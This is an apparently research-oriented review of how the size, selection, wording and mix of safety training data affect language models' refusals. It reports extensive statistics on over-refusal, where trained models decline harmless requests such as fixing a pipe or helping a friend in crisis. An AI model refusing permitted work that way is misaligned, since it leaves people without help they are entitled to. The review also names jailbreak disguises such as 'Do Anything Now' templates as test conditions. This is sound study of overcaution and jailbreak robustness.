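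TRIDENT-Core brought Llama's unsafe rate on disguised SALAD-Bench requests down to about 2%, while WildJailbreak's direct-only data left Llama 2 open to most disguises. These results seem to conflict, but both the tests and the training differed. WildJailbreak's test is harder because it contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one of several weaker models. WildTeaming at Scale also mixed its refusals with at least 150,000 helpful answers, while the last stage of training in the later study used only safety data. A model trained that way on thousands of refusals may decline a disguised request simply because it declines so many requests.

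The over-refusal results support that reading. These are the percentages of harmless requests refused in five test sets, again for Llama and then Qwen.

| Training set | XSTest | FalseReject | EvoRefuse | PHTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 56 / 34 | 44 / 30 | 73 / 66 | 68 / 42 | 19 / 5 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 | 59 / 41 | 37 / 34 | 69 / 67 | 66 / 50 | 16 / 9 |
| TRIDENT-Core, 2,400 | 58 / 38 | 35 / 31 | 67 / 63 | 65 / 39 | 15 / 7 |
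| TRIDENT-Core, 26,000 | 64 / 43 | 31 / 30 | 72 / 63 | 63 / 40 | 23 / 11 |
| WildJailbreak, 2,400 | 12 / 9 | 52 / 54 | 55 / 54 | 41 / 31 | 24 / 18 |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 6 / 6 | 49 / 56 | 48 / 48 | 33 / 26 | 7 / 5 |
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 35 / 19 | 11 / 9 | 52 / 34 | 28 / 14 | 14 / 4 |

Llama models trained on TRIDENT refuse around half of these harmless requests, and Qwen models refuse over a third. Using ten times as much data changes the averages by at most five points. Increasing WildJailbreak from 2,400 to 262,000 items lowers average over-refusal from 37% to 29% on Llama and from 33% to 28% on Qwen, where this drop is most of the benefit of the added data.

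Less is Safer has the best overall score on both models when safety and over-refusal count equally. Despite its name, it is less safe on direct requests than a random sample of TRIDENT-Edge. Qwen gives unsafe responses to 16.3% of direct S-Eval requests when trained on Less is Safer, against 3.9% with the random sample. Less is Safer scores better overall because it leads to fewer refusals of harmless requests, and half of its 2,400 examples are contrast examples. Training Llama on 2,400 refusals alone produced 2% unsafe responses and 56% over-refusal, while training it on 2,400 contrast examples alone produced 27% unsafe responses and 18% over-refusal.

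### What the small set costs

Li and colleagues report that training on Less is Safer took 0.99 GPU-hours, against 11.5 for TRIDENT-Core and 289.2 for WildJailbreak. The two larger figures are estimates for each dataset's original recipe, not results from the same-settings comparison. WildJailbreak's recipe includes Tulu2Mix, so much of its 289 hours goes to teaching a base model to follow instructions. The Less is Safer model had already learned this from Alpaca, and the 0.99 hours exclude that training. If training time scaled with the number of examples, the WildJailbreak data alone would take roughly 110 GPU-hours, which is closer to a hundred times the Less is Safer figure than three hundred.

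The saving also applies only to training, because a small final set can require a large pool to select from. The researchers chose their 1,200 prompts from the 18,773 in TRIDENT-Edge. *STAR-1* (2025), a set of about 1,000 examples for reasoning models, started from 529,816 collected harmful instructions.

### Choosing examples for coverage

To choose the 1,200 safety examples, Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as biological weapons or question marks. They scored each feature $j$ by how much more often it responds to safety prompts than to ordinary ones:

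$$
\text{Score}(j) = \operatorname{logodds}(p_j^{\text{safe}}) - \operatorname{logodds}(p_j^{\text{gen}}), \qquad \operatorname{logodds}(p) = \log\frac{p+\epsilon}{1-p+\epsilon}
$$

Here $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ is the share of TRIDENT-Edge prompts that activate the feature, $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ is the share of Alpaca prompts that do, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All 54,390 features with a positive score count as safety-related. This criterion is loose. For example, one of the fifty highest-scoring features responds to words about pedicures.

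The selection then runs one prompt at a time. At each step it takes the prompt $x$ that adds the most safety features not yet covered, per word:

$$
x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}
$$

Without dividing by the number of words $|x|$, the procedure would pick mostly long disguised requests, because long prompts activate more features. With the division, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked eighth, and a 212-word request that kept returning to the justification of violent protests ranked last.

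The other 1,200 examples began as harmless requests from OR-Bench. A model rewrote them until a safety classifier flagged them but another model still judged them harmless. In one, the user asks how to use makeup to cover scratches from a broken bracelet without alarming anyone.

To test the selection method by itself, the researchers picked 1,200 TRIDENT-Core examples in several ways and trained Llama on each selection.

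| Selection | S-Eval, direct | S-Eval, disguised | SALAD, direct | SALAD, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0 | 24.3 | 3.5 | 19.7 |
| Least coverage | 6.8 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 21.8 |
| Most coverage | 9.3 | 16.9 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| Most coverage per word | 6.4 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 10.0 |

Choosing safety examples for coverage roughly halved the unsafe rate on disguised SALAD-Bench requests. It helped less on direct requests, where the selection with the least coverage also beat the random one, so coverage can't fully explain that improvement.

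The size of the effect depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights. The researchers used a rate ten times lower for this test than for the main comparison, partly because it made differences between datasets easy to see. At the higher rate, training on a random 2,400 examples from the same pool had already reduced failures on disguised SALAD-Bench requests to 2.5%, leaving little for careful selection to improve. The exact choice of examples may also not matter much. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a different autoencoder, the new set shared only 914 of its 2,400 examples with the first, and its overall score was slightly higher on Qwen and three points lower on Llama.

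### Why variety can matter more than count

Once a model has learned to refuse one burglary request, it learns little from a hundred more, but it may learn something new from a request about forged prescriptions or the same burglary request hidden in program code. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing how varied the training data was. When they simplified TRIDENT-Core's vocabulary and trained on 3,000 examples, 27% of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, were of the most harmful kind, compared with 14% with the original wording. Models trained on only two areas of harm did slightly better in those areas and worse in the others.

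They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same underlying requests in different disguises. None of the training disguises were "Do Anything Now" prompts. Attacks using those prompts succeeded 49% of the time before training, 30% after training on past-tense rewrites alone, 26% after training on another single method and 20% after training on a mixture of six. The mixture's advantage was much larger when the test used a disguise that only the mixture had included. Training on varied disguises thus protects best against those included in the training, with a smaller benefit for unfamiliar ones.

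Small amounts of disguised data worked well in other kinds of training too. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used preference tuning on Llama and Qwen chat models that had already had safety training. Tuning on 2,000 samples reduced attack success by 10% to 30% on topics and disguises absent from the training data, and cost about $3 per 8-billion-parameter model. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, a quarter to a half of the available disguised examples usually worked about as well as all of them.

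More safety data does seem to help with one kind of request, those whose danger depends on specific facts. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Safety on these requests kept rising as they added data, while safety on prompts with malicious intent but no explicitly harmful content rose and then levelled off. Their example is acetomorphine, which sounds like the painkiller acetaminophen but is heroin. Without that fact, a model has no basis for refusing, however well it has learned to refuse, and each new fact may need its own training example.

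Tan and colleagues therefore chose 14,000 safety examples, including 10,000 of this factual kind. After training on them, 90% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to difficult real-world prompts were safe, compared with 78% after ordinary preference tuning on 60,000 examples. They also used a different training method with the smaller set, so the better choice of data may explain only part of the gain.

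### What changes along with the count

A larger dataset also means more updates to the model's weights. Under Li and colleagues' shared settings, 2,400 examples give 150 updates, the full TRIDENT-Edge about 1,170 and the full WildJailbreak about 16,300. When the full set does better, the cause could be the new examples or the additional updates. Training on the small subset for more passes would help separate these causes, although a model that sees the same 2,400 examples a hundred times would probably memorize them.

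Comparisons between datasets have more confounds. A random sample of 2,400 WildJailbreak examples contains about 1,200 refusals, while a TRIDENT sample of the same size contains 2,400. The requests also come from different generators, and the answers from different models. TRIDENT's better results on direct requests could come from better requests, clearer refusals, or having about twice as many refusals.

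The style of the contrast examples, which answer harmless requests, also carries over to the model's answers to harmful requests. In Less is Safer, 65% of these examples end with a sentence such as "I hope this helps." The Llama model trained on the full set ended 20% of its safe answers to disguised S-Eval requests the same way, while models trained only on the safety half of that set or on TRIDENT-Edge never did.

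## Over-refusal and the balance of the training mix

Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment but stayed flat with WildJailbreak, which is about half contrast examples. The number of refusals therefore can't be the only cause. The rest of the training mix and the wording of the refusals also matter.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Suppose the word "kill" appears in forty training requests, all harmful and all met with a refusal. A model can fit these examples equally well by recognizing an intent to hurt someone or by refusing whenever "kill" appears. Only a contrast example, such as the request to kill a Python process, separates the two rules. The form of a request can also become a cue. If nearly all the short commands in a mix lead to refusals, a model may start to refuse short commands. Bianchi and colleagues saw a related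 effect when models trained to refuse harmful questions still complied with many harmful commands.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether single words work as cues for refusal. They took 256 harmful requests, each containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", with responses that explained the problem but never formally declined. They then made five versions of this set, one for each word, by adding a stock refusal to the start of the roughly 51 responses to requests containing that word.

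When no training response began with a stock refusal, Llama-3.1-8B answered 88% of harmless requests containing "shoot". It answered 72% when the stock refusals were paired with "shoot" requests in training, and 88% to 90% when they were paired with any other word. The researchers repeated this with four models. In all 20 combinations of model and word, the model answered the fewest harmless requests containing the word, or tied for the fewest, when the refusals were paired with that word. There was some spillover, since the share of harmless "money" requests answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were paired with other words. Each group has only 50 test requests, so the individual figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern 20 times.

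Lu and colleagues trace the spread to the weights that different requests share. Training on a request $x$ with response $y$ also changes the model's predictions for another request $x'$. For the first token of the response, the change is approximately

$$
\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x',x) \, G(x,y)
$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G(x,y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores the model gives each possible token, and $A(x')$ converts changes in those scores into changes in log probability. The middle term, $K(x',x)$, measures how much a weight update on $x$ changes the scores for $x'$. When it is large, teaching the model to refuse $x$ makes it more likely to refuse $x'$.

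The researchers estimated $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. $K$ between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high at the start of safety training and barely changed during it, so the overlap seems to come from pretraining, and instruction tuning does not remove it. Refusals also spread somewhat to ordinary requests. When asked to describe how a hurricane forms, a small Qwen model gave stock refusals a combined probability of about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

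Contrast examples should reduce over-refusal by training the model to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues added harmless XSTest prompts to their re-run of the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs mix, and the effect varied by model. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests fell from 66% to 47% on Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 41% on Llama-3-8B and rose slightly on the smallest model.

A separate stage before safety training worked better. It pushed apart the model's internal representations of 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts, and the researchers then trained on the original mix. OR-Bench refusals dropped to 29% on Qwen2.5-7B and 15% on Llama-3-8B, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only one or two points. However, a judge model preferred answers from the models trained without this stage about 54% of the time. The safety training pairs were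 the same with or without it, so the drop in over-refusal came from the earlier change in how the model represented the prompts.

### Why the wording of the response matters

A refusal usually combines a stock phrase with an explanation. In their main experiment, Kim and Kim separated the two. They mixed 1,024 general pairs from Alpaca with 256 safety examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset, and had a language model edit each safe response into a bare refusal, a reason without a refusal, or a refusal followed by a reason. They kept the requests and training settings the same. For a request about making counterfeit money, the reason-only version contains the explanation that such behavior is illegal and can bring severe penalties, but no apology or "I cannot".

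They also repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Safety examples | Bare refusal | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 39 | 71 |
| 512 | 32 | 37 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 36 | 71 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 35 | 70 |

All twelve models complied with at most 6% of the plainly harmful requests in two test sets. A developer who looked only at those tests would miss that one model answers 16% of the harmless prompts and another 75%. Every doubling of the safety data made over-refusal worse with bare refusals, but eight times as much data made almost no difference with reasons alone.

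Over-refusal may have grown partly because safety data made up a larger share of the mix. If the general data stayed at 1,024 pairs, as in the main experiment, the safety examples grew from a fifth of the mix to two-thirds. But that applies equally to all three columns, so it can't explain the differences between them.

A plausible explanation is that a bare refusal is nearly the same sentence whatever the request, so a model can predict it from a crude cue. To predict a reason that mentions counterfeiting, the model has to use what the request is about. In another comparison that supports this explanation, Llama answered 80% of the harmless prompts when the reasons named the requested action, and 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior" or "such a request".

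The fixed opening also increases over-refusal by itself, even when it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason-only response, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%. Presumably the phrase marked out the safety examples, so a model that began an answer with it was likely to continue with a warning. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one of these models thanked the user, warned that pipe work can be dangerous and recommended a professional. The reason-only model trained without the phrase explained how to use epoxy putty.

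Replacing the original refusals with 15 differently worded ones helped somewhat, raising the share of prompts the model answered from 39% to 55%. Moving the refusal from the start of the response to the end raised the figure to 60%. The length of the response was not the main factor, since one-sentence reasons worked as well as longer ones.

Leaving out the refusal does not completely solve the problem. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reason-only share fell from 65% to 54% as the safety data grew. The method can also make a model comply with slightly more harmful requests. With 256 examples, Mistral-7B complied with 6% of one set of harmful requests, compared with none when the training responses also contained a refusal. On four further benchmarks, some with disguised requests, the two versions did about equally well.

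The absolute figures look low partly because the judge counted any answer to a harmless prompt as a refusal if the answer contained a disclaimer or ethical caution. Under the same judge, Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the harmless prompts and complied with only 4% to 7% of the harmful ones.

### Ordinary data around the refusals

Without any helpful examples in the training mix, fewer than 1,000 refusals can make a model refuse most harmless prompts. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone, with 32 examples per step. Three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 steps (320 refusals), and the other two did so within 30 (960 refusals). In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, similar numbers of refusals mixed with 20,000 general pairs produced most of the safety benefit.

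A project at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing had a milder form of the problem. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. After instruction tuning on 291,223 pairs, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. The team then trained it separately for safety on a small mix of refusals, harmless requests with helpful answers, and general data.

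At one point the team expanded its harmful source requests from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusals, but left the general data at 200 examples, so its share of the mix fell from about half to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 17 of 34 harmless test requests. It fell to 8 of 34 when the team increased the general data to 1,700 examples. Some of the remaining errors were serious, because the model refused people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Adding more examples of helpful answers, including repeated ones about such crises, reduced over-refusals to 4.

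The team then kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and varied only the general data, from 10% to 60% of the mix.

| General data in the mix | Refusals in the mix | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

Over-refusal fell from 11 requests (32.4%) to 2 (5.9%) as general data rose to half of the training mix, while the refusal examples stayed the same. That drop is probably real. The apparent rise at 60% is only two requests, and the safety results differ by only one or two, so the table doesn't show which ratio is best. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40% but call the result exploratory. They trained only one model at each setting. The larger mixes also meant more training steps, which may account for some of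 the improvement.

The project's own results show how noisy these tests are. The final model's training mix contained 1,700 general examples, or 48.3%, almost the same share as in the 50% run. Yet the final model refused 4 of the 34 harmless requests, while the other run refused 2. The team therefore wrote larger tests for the final model. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests that were not in its training data, and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The script that counted refusals missed some with unusual wording. A manual check of the six responses to harmful requests that it had not counted as refusals found only one that was truly harmful.

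### The same share in different models

The mix of helpful answers and refusals that works best for one model may work poorly for another. Zbib and colleagues also trained their five models on such mixes and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts written by people. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

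| Model | Before training | 30% refusals | 5% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19 / 86 | 28 / 95 | 18 / 92 |
| Fanar 9B | 29 / 75 | 15 / 88 (at 25%) | 9 / 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 / 80 | 36 / 95 | 26 / 93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 / 71 | 35 / 96 | 23 / 92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 / 70 | 31 / 96 | 19 / 92 |

When refusals make up 5% of the training mix, the share often quoted from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment, over-refusal ranges from 9% to 26%. Fanar and ALLaM became both safer and more willing to answer harmless prompts, while the other three models became safer but over-refused more. Fanar needed a larger share of refusals in its training mix than the others to refuse close to 90% of harmful prompts.

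With so many test prompts, these differences are well outside sampling error. The automatic judge is a weaker point, since it agreed with human labels on 88.7% of a checked sample. The researchers also did not keep the exact number of examples in each mix, so the columns may differ in the amount of training as well as the ratio. That could matter a good deal, because in a run with 30% refusals, ALLaM refused 40% of harmless prompts after 50 steps but only 19% after 200, while its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 98% to 92%.

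The balance also shifted with the form of writing. Zbib and colleagues trained each model on its best mixture and tested it on a separate set of prompts in Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters. Llama refused 57% of the harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 3B refused only 35% of the harmful ones. All the harmful training requests were in Modern Standard Arabic, which may be why the refusals carried over poorly.

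More safety data can reduce over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safe Hausa responses, with no general data. With 3,000 human-corrected examples, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of 200 harmless requests. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine-translated examples lowered this to 24.5%.

Much of the improvement may come from practice in Hausa, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the result with bare refusals. The judge also counted unhelpful non-answers as false refusals, and a model that barely writes Hausa gives many of them. The original model had a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests for the same reason. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, it rambled about the shop, and 96% of its responses to harmful requests were of low quality. The extra 7,000 examples made the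 model more fluent in Hausa as well as less prone to refuse.

### Preference tuning as a correction

Preference tuning with DPO can in principle correct over-refusal directly, by training on pairs that mark a helpful answer as better than a refusal. The evidence so far suggests that DPO is better at adjusting when a model refuses than at teaching it to refuse.

Menezes and colleagues tried three times to teach refusal this way, twice on an earlier version of their model, and failed each time. The first attempt used pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset, the second paired the model's own harmful answers with good refusals, and the third used about 28,400 pairs from third parties. In the second attempt, the model favored the refusal in almost every training pair but refused none of the 16 held-out harmful requests.

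The size of DPO's reward margin shows how this can happen. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log ratio between the two responses' probabilities. The team reported a margin of 1.03 with $\beta = 0.1$, so training had made the refusal about $e^{10.3}$, or 30,000, times more likely relative to the harmful answer. But that factor covers the whole response, and spread over 50 tokens it is only 1.23 per token. A model that almost never starts a refusal can improve that much and still begin every answer by complying.

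When instruction tuning had already taught a model to refuse, DPO changed its behavior, but not always for the better. In the Arabic experiments, it lowered over-refusal on Qwen2.5 7B from 18.6% to 13.7%, but refusals of harmful prompts also fell by three points. On Llama, it raised over-refusal from 22.0% to 31.3%, even though the preference pairs explicitly marked helpful answers to harmless requests as preferred.

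In Hausa, DPO brought over-refusal down to 11%, close to the 9.6% measured before any training. The quality of the model's refusals also fell back almost to its level before training. Some responses were nearly identical to the original model's, and others switched to Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model more precisely when to refuse, but the figures fit at least as well with DPO having undone most of the earlier training.

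### What harmless twins and general data each contribute

The largest of these mixes shows that general data and contrast examples protect against different errors. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a safety set in 44 languages from templates. They replaced the dangerous phrases in a harmful request with slots, translated the rest, and filled the slots with either harmful or harmless terms. Each harmful request can have a harmless counterpart with almost the same wording, so the shared wording no longer predicts a refusal.

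Their training mix has about 2.26 million examples:

| Type of example | Number | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with refusals | 208,000 | 10.5% |
| Harmless twins and other contrast examples | 176,000 | 13.0% |
| Short harmless requests | 25,000 | 3.0% |
| General instructions | 1,851,000 | 73.5% |

As in Less is Safer, about half of the requests in the safety data get a helpful answer. The short harmless requests presumably keep the model from learning to refuse requests just because they are short. The researchers did not test that group separately, but they trained some models without the general instructions.

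Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, refused under 1% of XSTest's harmless look-alike prompts with or without the general data. But removing that data raised over-refusal on 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from 4.6% to 38.7%, and from 5.2% to 66.6% in a newer version of Apertus. Testing only on XSTest would have missed this increase. The twins seem to have been enough to prevent the kind of confusion they were built for, while the general data kept refusals from spreading across a technical subject.

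The effect again depended on the starting model. The next table gives percentages for three chat models before the new training, after instruction tuning on the mix, and after a further round of DPO. The first two tests are multilingual, and OR-Bench is in English.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Harmless twins refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
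| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

The same data reduced OR-Bench refusals by two-thirds on Apertus but increased them almost eightfold on Llama. On Olmo, the two measures of over-refusal moved in opposite directions. DPO then lowered refusals of the twins on all three models. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 preference pairs taught the model to answer harmless requests, so its DPO round mostly trained against over-refusal.

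Some of the measured over-refusal may be reasonable caution. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked. They often disagreed because a softened request still read as harmful. The researchers' judge model also classified about a fifth of OR-Bench's requests as harmful.

After training on this mix, the Apertus base model refused 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts (one in 250) and complied with 1.5% of the unsafe ones. Kim and Kim's Llama was trained on a hundredth as many refusals, 2,048 bare ones, but failed to answer 84% of the same harmless prompts. The models differ, and Kim and Kim's judge was stricter, but neither seems likely to explain a gap of that size. Predicting how a model will treat harmless requests therefore takes more than the number of safety examples. It also requires other details of the training, including the wording of the refusals, the helpful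 answers beside them and the model being trained.

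## Removing the safety data: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Most of the experiments so far added safety data to a training mix. In an ablation, developers instead remove the safety data from a finished recipe for a general-purpose assistant and train again. A well-documented case is Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released in November 2024.

### The Tülu 3 recipe

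In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), Ai2 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages. It first instruction-tuned them on 939,344 examples, then applied DPO, using about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and precisely worded instructions.

Most of the instruction-tuning mix teaches mathematics, programming, general knowledge and chat. Three of its datasets are there for safety.

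| Dataset | Examples | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| Total | 110,983 | 11.8% |

The total is 55 times the largest safety set in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment, but its share of the training data is only slightly higher than the 9.1% in that experiment.

Many of these examples are not refusals of harmful requests. About half of WildJailbreak consists of contrast examples, and WildGuardMix also includes harmless requests. CoCoNot covers unsafe requests and four other kinds that a model should not simply carry out: incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with no determinate answer, and requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking about its weekend. It also has contrast examples, which Lambert and colleagues found helpful against over-refusal. The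 number of refusals of harmful requests is therefore well below 110,983 and may be closer to half that.

The prompts came from OpenAI's GPT models, real conversations with chatbots, human annotators and older datasets. Ai2 generally kept existing responses written by people or leading models. It used GPT-4o to replace responses written by weaker models, such as those in WildGuardMix. Ai2 also deleted training prompts that shared long runs of text with the test prompts, which removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix.

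Ai2 trained on the mix for two passes in batches of 128, so a batch held about 15 safety examples on average. Their influence was probably smaller than their share of the batch, because Ai2 gave every token equal weight in the loss and a refusal is usually shorter than a worked mathematics solution.

Ai2 released the whole data mix, the training and testing code, and a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, so other researchers can inspect the data, change it and train again.

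### What the safety average measures

Ai2's safety score is the plain average of six tests:

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless look-alikes |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 items, direct and disguised |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts based on 13 attack methods |
| Do Anything Now | 300 harmful requests inside the online templates |
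| WildJailbreak test set | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all disguised |

A classifier called WildGuard decides whether each response is a refusal. The WildGuard team built WildGuardMix to train it. WildGuardTest and the WildJailbreak test set come from the same projects as two of the training sets, though their wording may not overlap. A model trained on those sets may therefore do better on these tests than on attacks from other sources.

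Missed refusals also lower the average much more than over-refusal does. Only XSTest and the WildJailbreak test set include harmless requests that a model must answer to score well. A model that refused everything would get about 44% on XSTest, 50% on the WildJailbreak set and 100% on the other four, for an average of about 82%. A model that never refused would average about 18%.

K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, comes close to the first case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a later Ai2 model family, used the same six tests to compare Ai2's models with others. K2-V2 had the highest average among the large reasoning models, 88.5. It refused 99.6% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak set but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

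### The ablation

Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model again without the three safety datasets. The table gives scores after instruction tuning only.

| Test | Full mix | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 29.3 | 29.5 |
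| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter programming) | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 60.1 | 58.0 |

The safety score is one of twelve, so its contribution to the fall in the overall average is

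$$
\frac{93.1-74.7}{12} \approx 1.5 \text{ points, out of a total fall of about } 2.05
$$

That accounts for three-quarters of the fall. The other eleven scores fell by an average of about 0.6 points. Reading, programming and following precise instructions fell the most, while mathematics scores rose slightly.

Lambert and colleagues conclude that the safety data are "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that adding them changes safety and leaves other skills roughly unchanged. The table supports this, because removing the safety data should have raised the other scores if refusals interfered with ordinary abilities, and on average it did not.

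The small losses outside safety probably mean little. Five runs of the full recipe that differed only in their random seed had overall averages between 59.8 and 60.1, and Ai2 kept the best run as its model, so the ablated model is being compared with the best of five. If the removed examples weren't replaced, the ablated model also received about 1,700 fewer updates than the full recipe's 14,700. Neither difference is nearly enough to explain the drop in safety.

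Ai2's later trials with much smaller mixes gave less consistent results. While designing the Olmo 3 data, Ettinger and colleagues took 100,000 general examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, so safety data could make up as much as half the mix. In a mix for reasoning models, adding safety data raised the AlpacaEval score from 19 to 33 and slightly lowered the programming score. In a mix for ordinary chat models, the average over eight tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0, and the programming score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding instruction-following data lowered that programming score almost as much, so the loss was not specific to safety data. The Tülu 3 result is good evidence that a large mix can contain 12% safety data with little loss of other skills, but it doesn't show that the same is true for any share in any mix.

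### Why 74.7 is not the score of a model without safety data

In the ablation, removing about 111,000 safety examples lowered the safety score by 18 points, to 74.7. That is still far above the score of about 18 that a model would get if it never refused, and almost the same as the 75.2 that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored after Meta's own safety training.

The most likely reason is that the remaining 828,000 examples still contain refusals. They include 100,000 real conversations between users and GPT-4, which Ai2 took from the WildChat dataset. GPT-4 refused many harmful requests, and a model trained to imitate its answers will learn to refuse some of them too. The mix also includes about 7,000 examples from Open Assistant, which Bianchi and colleagues suspected also contains refusals.

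*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) argues that refusals in training data strongly affect how safely a model behaves, but that little is known about how common they are because most training datasets are proprietary. When the WildJailbreak researchers removed refusals from the training mix for Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, compliance with direct harmful requests nearly tripled.

Lambert and colleagues also tested other models that had only instruction tuning, all built on Llama 3 or 3.1 with about 8 billion parameters:

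| Model | Safety average |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3, full mix | 93.1 |
| Tülu 3 without its safety datasets | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 trained on the Tülu 2 mix | 70.7 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 47.8 |
| RLHFlow SFT V2 | 43.5 |

Judging by MAmmoTH2 and RLHFlow SFT V2, two models from other research groups, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with few refusals in its data may score in the 40s. If so, the incidental refusals in Tülu 3's ordinary data added roughly 30 points, and the dedicated safety datasets added 18 more. Lambert and colleagues do not report this result. It is an inference from models that differ in many ways, and some of the gap could come from data quality. Neither MAmmoTH2 nor RLHFlow SFT V2 is a controlled baseline with every refusal removed.

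A cleaner ablation would remove both the safety data and the refusals in the ordinary data. Other researchers could run this ablation because Ai2 published the mix, but they would have to find all the refusals, including those that don't use stock phrases.

### All or nothing

The ablation compares training on 110,983 safety examples with training on none. It tests no amount in between, so it can't show how many the model needed. Adding more examples may have made little difference after the first few thousand, as was the case for direct requests in the WildJailbreak scaling experiment, or it may have kept helping up to the full 110,983.

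Lambert and colleagues trained on smaller samples of their mix, but those samples kept the proportions of the full mix. The safety data shrank along with everything else, so its effect still can't be separated from that of the other data.

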